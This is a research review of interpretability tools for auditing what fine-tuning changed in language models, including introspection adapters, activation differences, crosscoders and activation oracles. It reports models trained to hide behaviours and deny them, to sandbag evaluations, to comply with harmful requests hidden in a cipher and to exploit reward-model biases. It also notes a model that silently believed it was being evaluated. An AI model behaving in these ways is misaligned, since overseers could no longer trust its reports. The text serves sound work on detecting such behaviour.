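They tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as covertly promoting a country's interests. Its makers had trained these models not to confess. An investigating agent talks to each model, uses one extra tool and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals.

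Because the agent gets ten guesses, nine can be wrong without affecting the score. This matters because Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapters often attribute behaviours from the training set to models that don't have them, especially when attached to the original model. The adapter described misaligned behaviours in AuditBench models less often when its training examples included harmless role-play models (25.6% of the time instead of 40.5%).

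Another test measured whether the adapter could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. Something like sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of its responses about two models that did sandbag, and in 15.8% of its responses about comparable models that didn't. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such response would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%, which is a reason to investigate further but not much more.

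Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter could report a behaviour without its condition or its cause. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The method identified the loss of refusals at least once in seven of them, but the adapter never mentioned the cipher. A further model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The adapter brought out 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the aim that connected them. (The model had learned 15 of the 16 directly in training and had generalised to the other.)

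A simple intervention can produce some of these reports. In Qwen3-14B, one constant vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the baseline. A constant vector can't contain the answers for hundreds of different fine-tunes, so much of the information must already be available in the fine-tuned models. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapters draw out an existing ability, but they don't claim to know how it works.

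### Traces in activation differences

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can be visible even while a model reads something unrelated. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 passages of web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

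δ̄ = average of (h(fine-tuned) − h(original))

The researchers read this vector in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt made of repeated words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and recorded which words the model predicted. Second, they used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For one model, trained only on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

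An agent based on GPT-5 was given these results and had to describe what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned, as a test of how informative the results are. It could also send a few prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Agents without the activation differences got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more. A grader, given what each model had actually learned, scored the descriptions from 1 to 5.

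| Information given to the agent | Extra prompts | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For models trained on documents containing false facts, a grade of 2 requires only the general subject, such as baking. Higher grades require particular claims, such as the advice to bake cakes at 450 degrees. So the 91% figure mostly measures how often the agent found the general subject. The agent gave a detailed description for fewer than a third of the models.

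An average over unrelated text also picks up only what the fine-tune adds almost everywhere. This fits the finding by Gröger and colleagues that much of what an adapter adds is constant. But a behaviour that stays completely inactive until a trigger appears might leave no trace in the average.

### How much the traces depend on narrow training

Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favoring cake-related words in any text. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the original model's value. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models they tried, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the shift were a harmful bias outside the training subject.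 Predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse in Gemma, but similar replacements along unrelated directions also made them slightly worse.

The researchers then mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, so the trace weakened partly because the model had learned less. Belief weakened much less in the other two models, which suggests training can often implant a fact without making it so easy to detect.

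The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a particular domain fell in between. The high grades are therefore good evidence that these 33 models are easy to diagnose, but they probably overstate how well the method would work on a commercial model with varied training data.

The same concern applies to other blind tests. Goel and colleagues trained each of their news models on 100 versions of one story, an extremely narrow training set. Shenoy and colleagues took some precautions, such as mixing ordinary conversations into their training data. In one of their categories, only 6 to 15% of the examples showed the behaviour.

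### Crosscoders

An average difference gives one vector per token position, which may combine several changes. A crosscoder tries to separate them. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. If a and b are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, the crosscoder represents both by the same short list of active features z and reconstructs them separately:

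â = W_base z and b̂ = W_ft z

Each feature therefore has two directions, one for each model. To find features that fine-tuning introduced, researchers compare the lengths of these directions:

R = ‖d_ft‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

A feature whose direction has the same length in both models has R = 0.5 and belongs to both. If its direction has length zero in the original model, R is 1, and the feature belongs only to the fine-tuned model.

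*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) explains why ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and it is trained to reduce total error. Suppose a common feature removes 4 units of error on half of all tokens, and a feature from the fine-tune removes 4 units on one token in a hundred. The first reduces the average error by 2 units per token and the second by only 0.04, so training only weakly pushes the crosscoder to learn the second, even if it matters far more for the changed behaviour.

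Delta-Crosscoder sets aside 80% of its features for differences between the models and adds a second error to its training objective:

‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base)z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the features set aside for differences, so shared features can't help explain what changed. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers, which made the differences more frequent in the training data.

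They tested it on ten altered models from the same four families that Minder and colleagues used. For each model, they took the three features with the highest R, steered with them and looked at the texts that activated them most. They found a feature connected to the trained behaviour in all ten models, while three older crosscoder designs did so in only four to six. For example, the original Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers added the feature from the cake fine-tune.

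Two features were useful in models with emergent misalignment. Adding the first made the model give harmful advice. Adding the second made it refuse even harmless questions, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones. A reader told only the training topic, such as "risky financial advice", would not have guessed that fine-tuning had also affected refusal.

The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a feature was relevant, so the score of ten out of ten doesn't come from a blind test. In a separate test, they gave a GPT-5.2 grader only the steered answers and the texts that activated the feature most, and asked it to infer the fine-tuning objective. The results were similar to the best ones Minder and colleagues had reported for false facts and emergent misalignment, perfect for the secret-word game, and lower for the model that liked cats. But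 the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data by default, so the grader could have recognised the subject directly if some of the texts it saw came from there. Kassem and colleagues say that leaving out the fine-tuning data didn't change their results qualitatively.

They also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama, and the R values of the features reserved for differences all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out the worst kind of false alarm, but it is an easy test because the difference between the copies is exactly zero. A model fine-tuned on varied, harmless text would be a better control, since its activations would change without producing any striking new behaviour.

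### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools generate descriptions in words directly from activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, the model being examined had to help the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the goal and the secret word.

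However, an oracle may answer correctly without detecting what the fine-tune changed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. If the suspect model has just given hints about leaves and bark, the oracle could guess "tree" from the hints alone. One control is to have the original model read the same hints, then ask the oracle the same question about its activations. If the answer stays the same, it probably reflects the text rather than the weight change.

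*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need labelled answers. One language model turns an activation into a description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards both models when the result closely matches the original. A close match shows that the description contains information about the activation, but training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true as a person would read them. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training, and agents that used them outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

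Both tools describe model states. To explain an intervention, researchers must compare the tools' output with and without the intervention, or use a version that works on differences. Such tools may also give misleading results when applied to a difference between activations, as the ordinary SAEs that Mayne and colleagues tested did.

Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested a more direct approach. He added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model about it. Models could sometimes detect and name the concept, but this ability is inconsistent and depends on context, as Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). Naming the concept is also ambiguous evidence that the model detected the vector, because a vector for the ocean may simply make the model more likely to write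 "ocean".

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to research that could help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs may miss more problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one such method, natural language autoencoders, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed that it was being evaluated but did not say so.

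### Side effects that nobody planned

In nearly all of these tests, the right answer is a change the researchers deliberately trained into the model. Yoshida and colleagues instead took 213 adapters that other people had published for their own purposes and measured how each had changed the model's safety. The table compares the tests' criteria for a correct description.

| Test | Training topic | Behaviour | Mechanism | Side effects |
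|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Yes, a topic or headline | Only the trigger, in a separate test | No | No |
| Shenoy and colleagues, on AuditBench | No | Yes, as a general description | No | No |
| Minder and colleagues | Yes, with details for higher grades | Partly | No | Only general misalignment, in the higher grades for those models |
| Kassem and colleagues | Yes, by the same grades | Partly | Partly, by steering with single features | As for Minder and colleagues |
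| Yoshida and colleagues | No | Change in compliance with harmful requests | No | Yes, in 13 safety categories |

None of the tests requires a method to predict the fine-tuned model's answers to new prompts, which would be the most direct test of a claim about behaviour. The crosscoder comes closest to identifying a mechanism, because adding one of its features can be enough to produce the behaviour. But the experiments don't show how the fine-tuned weights activate that feature or what later layers do with it.

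Yoshida and colleagues gave 1,523 harmful requests to the original and adapted versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For each category, such as fraud or malware, they computed

change = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

and trained introspection adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. They compared a standard adapter with one that receives the original layer's output and the fine-tune's contribution as separate inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

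| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common training label | 64.6 / 53.7 | 43.7 / 45.0 | 48.4 / 51.0 |
| Asking the fine-tuned model | 12.9 / 29.4 | 26.7 / 23.2 | 22.3 / 31.8 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 66.4 / 50.9 | 64.8 / 64.7 | 45.0 / 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 / 52.7 | 62.1 / 60.9 | 47.0 / 43.6 |
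| Adapter with separate inputs | 72.6 / 60.6 | 66.9 / 61.2 | 56.3 / 51.9 |

The last column is closest to how someone would use the method on an unfamiliar model with an unexpected problem. There, the best adapter beat the constant guess by 8 points in Qwen and by 1 point in Gemma. Even that 1 point probably means little, because on a measure that gives each of the three labels equal weight, the Gemma adapter scored 26.3, below the 31.3 for random guessing. This is presumably because it gave the most common label most of the time. The researchers held out only about a tenth of the 213 adapters for testing, so all the results for new models come from roughly 20 adapters.

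Normally, a fine-tune's contribution goes straight into the layer's output and affects everything that follows. When the introspection adapter has separate inputs, that contribution reaches later layers only through the adapter's trained matrices. This is closer to the original model describing a record of the change than to the fine-tuned model describing itself. When Yoshida and colleagues restored the direct contribution, Qwen's performance fell on average, though it varied a lot between training runs.

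They also trained the adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words on how a model's behaviour had changed. A judge compared these with reference reports by a language model that had seen answers from both versions of the model. Both kinds of adapter did better than asking the fine-tuned model, and the one with separate inputs did best in every setting. Such reports could mention changes that a single label leaves out, but all 13 categories concern compliance with harmful requests, so a report could score perfectly without mentioning that a fine-tune had also made the model worse at arithmetic.
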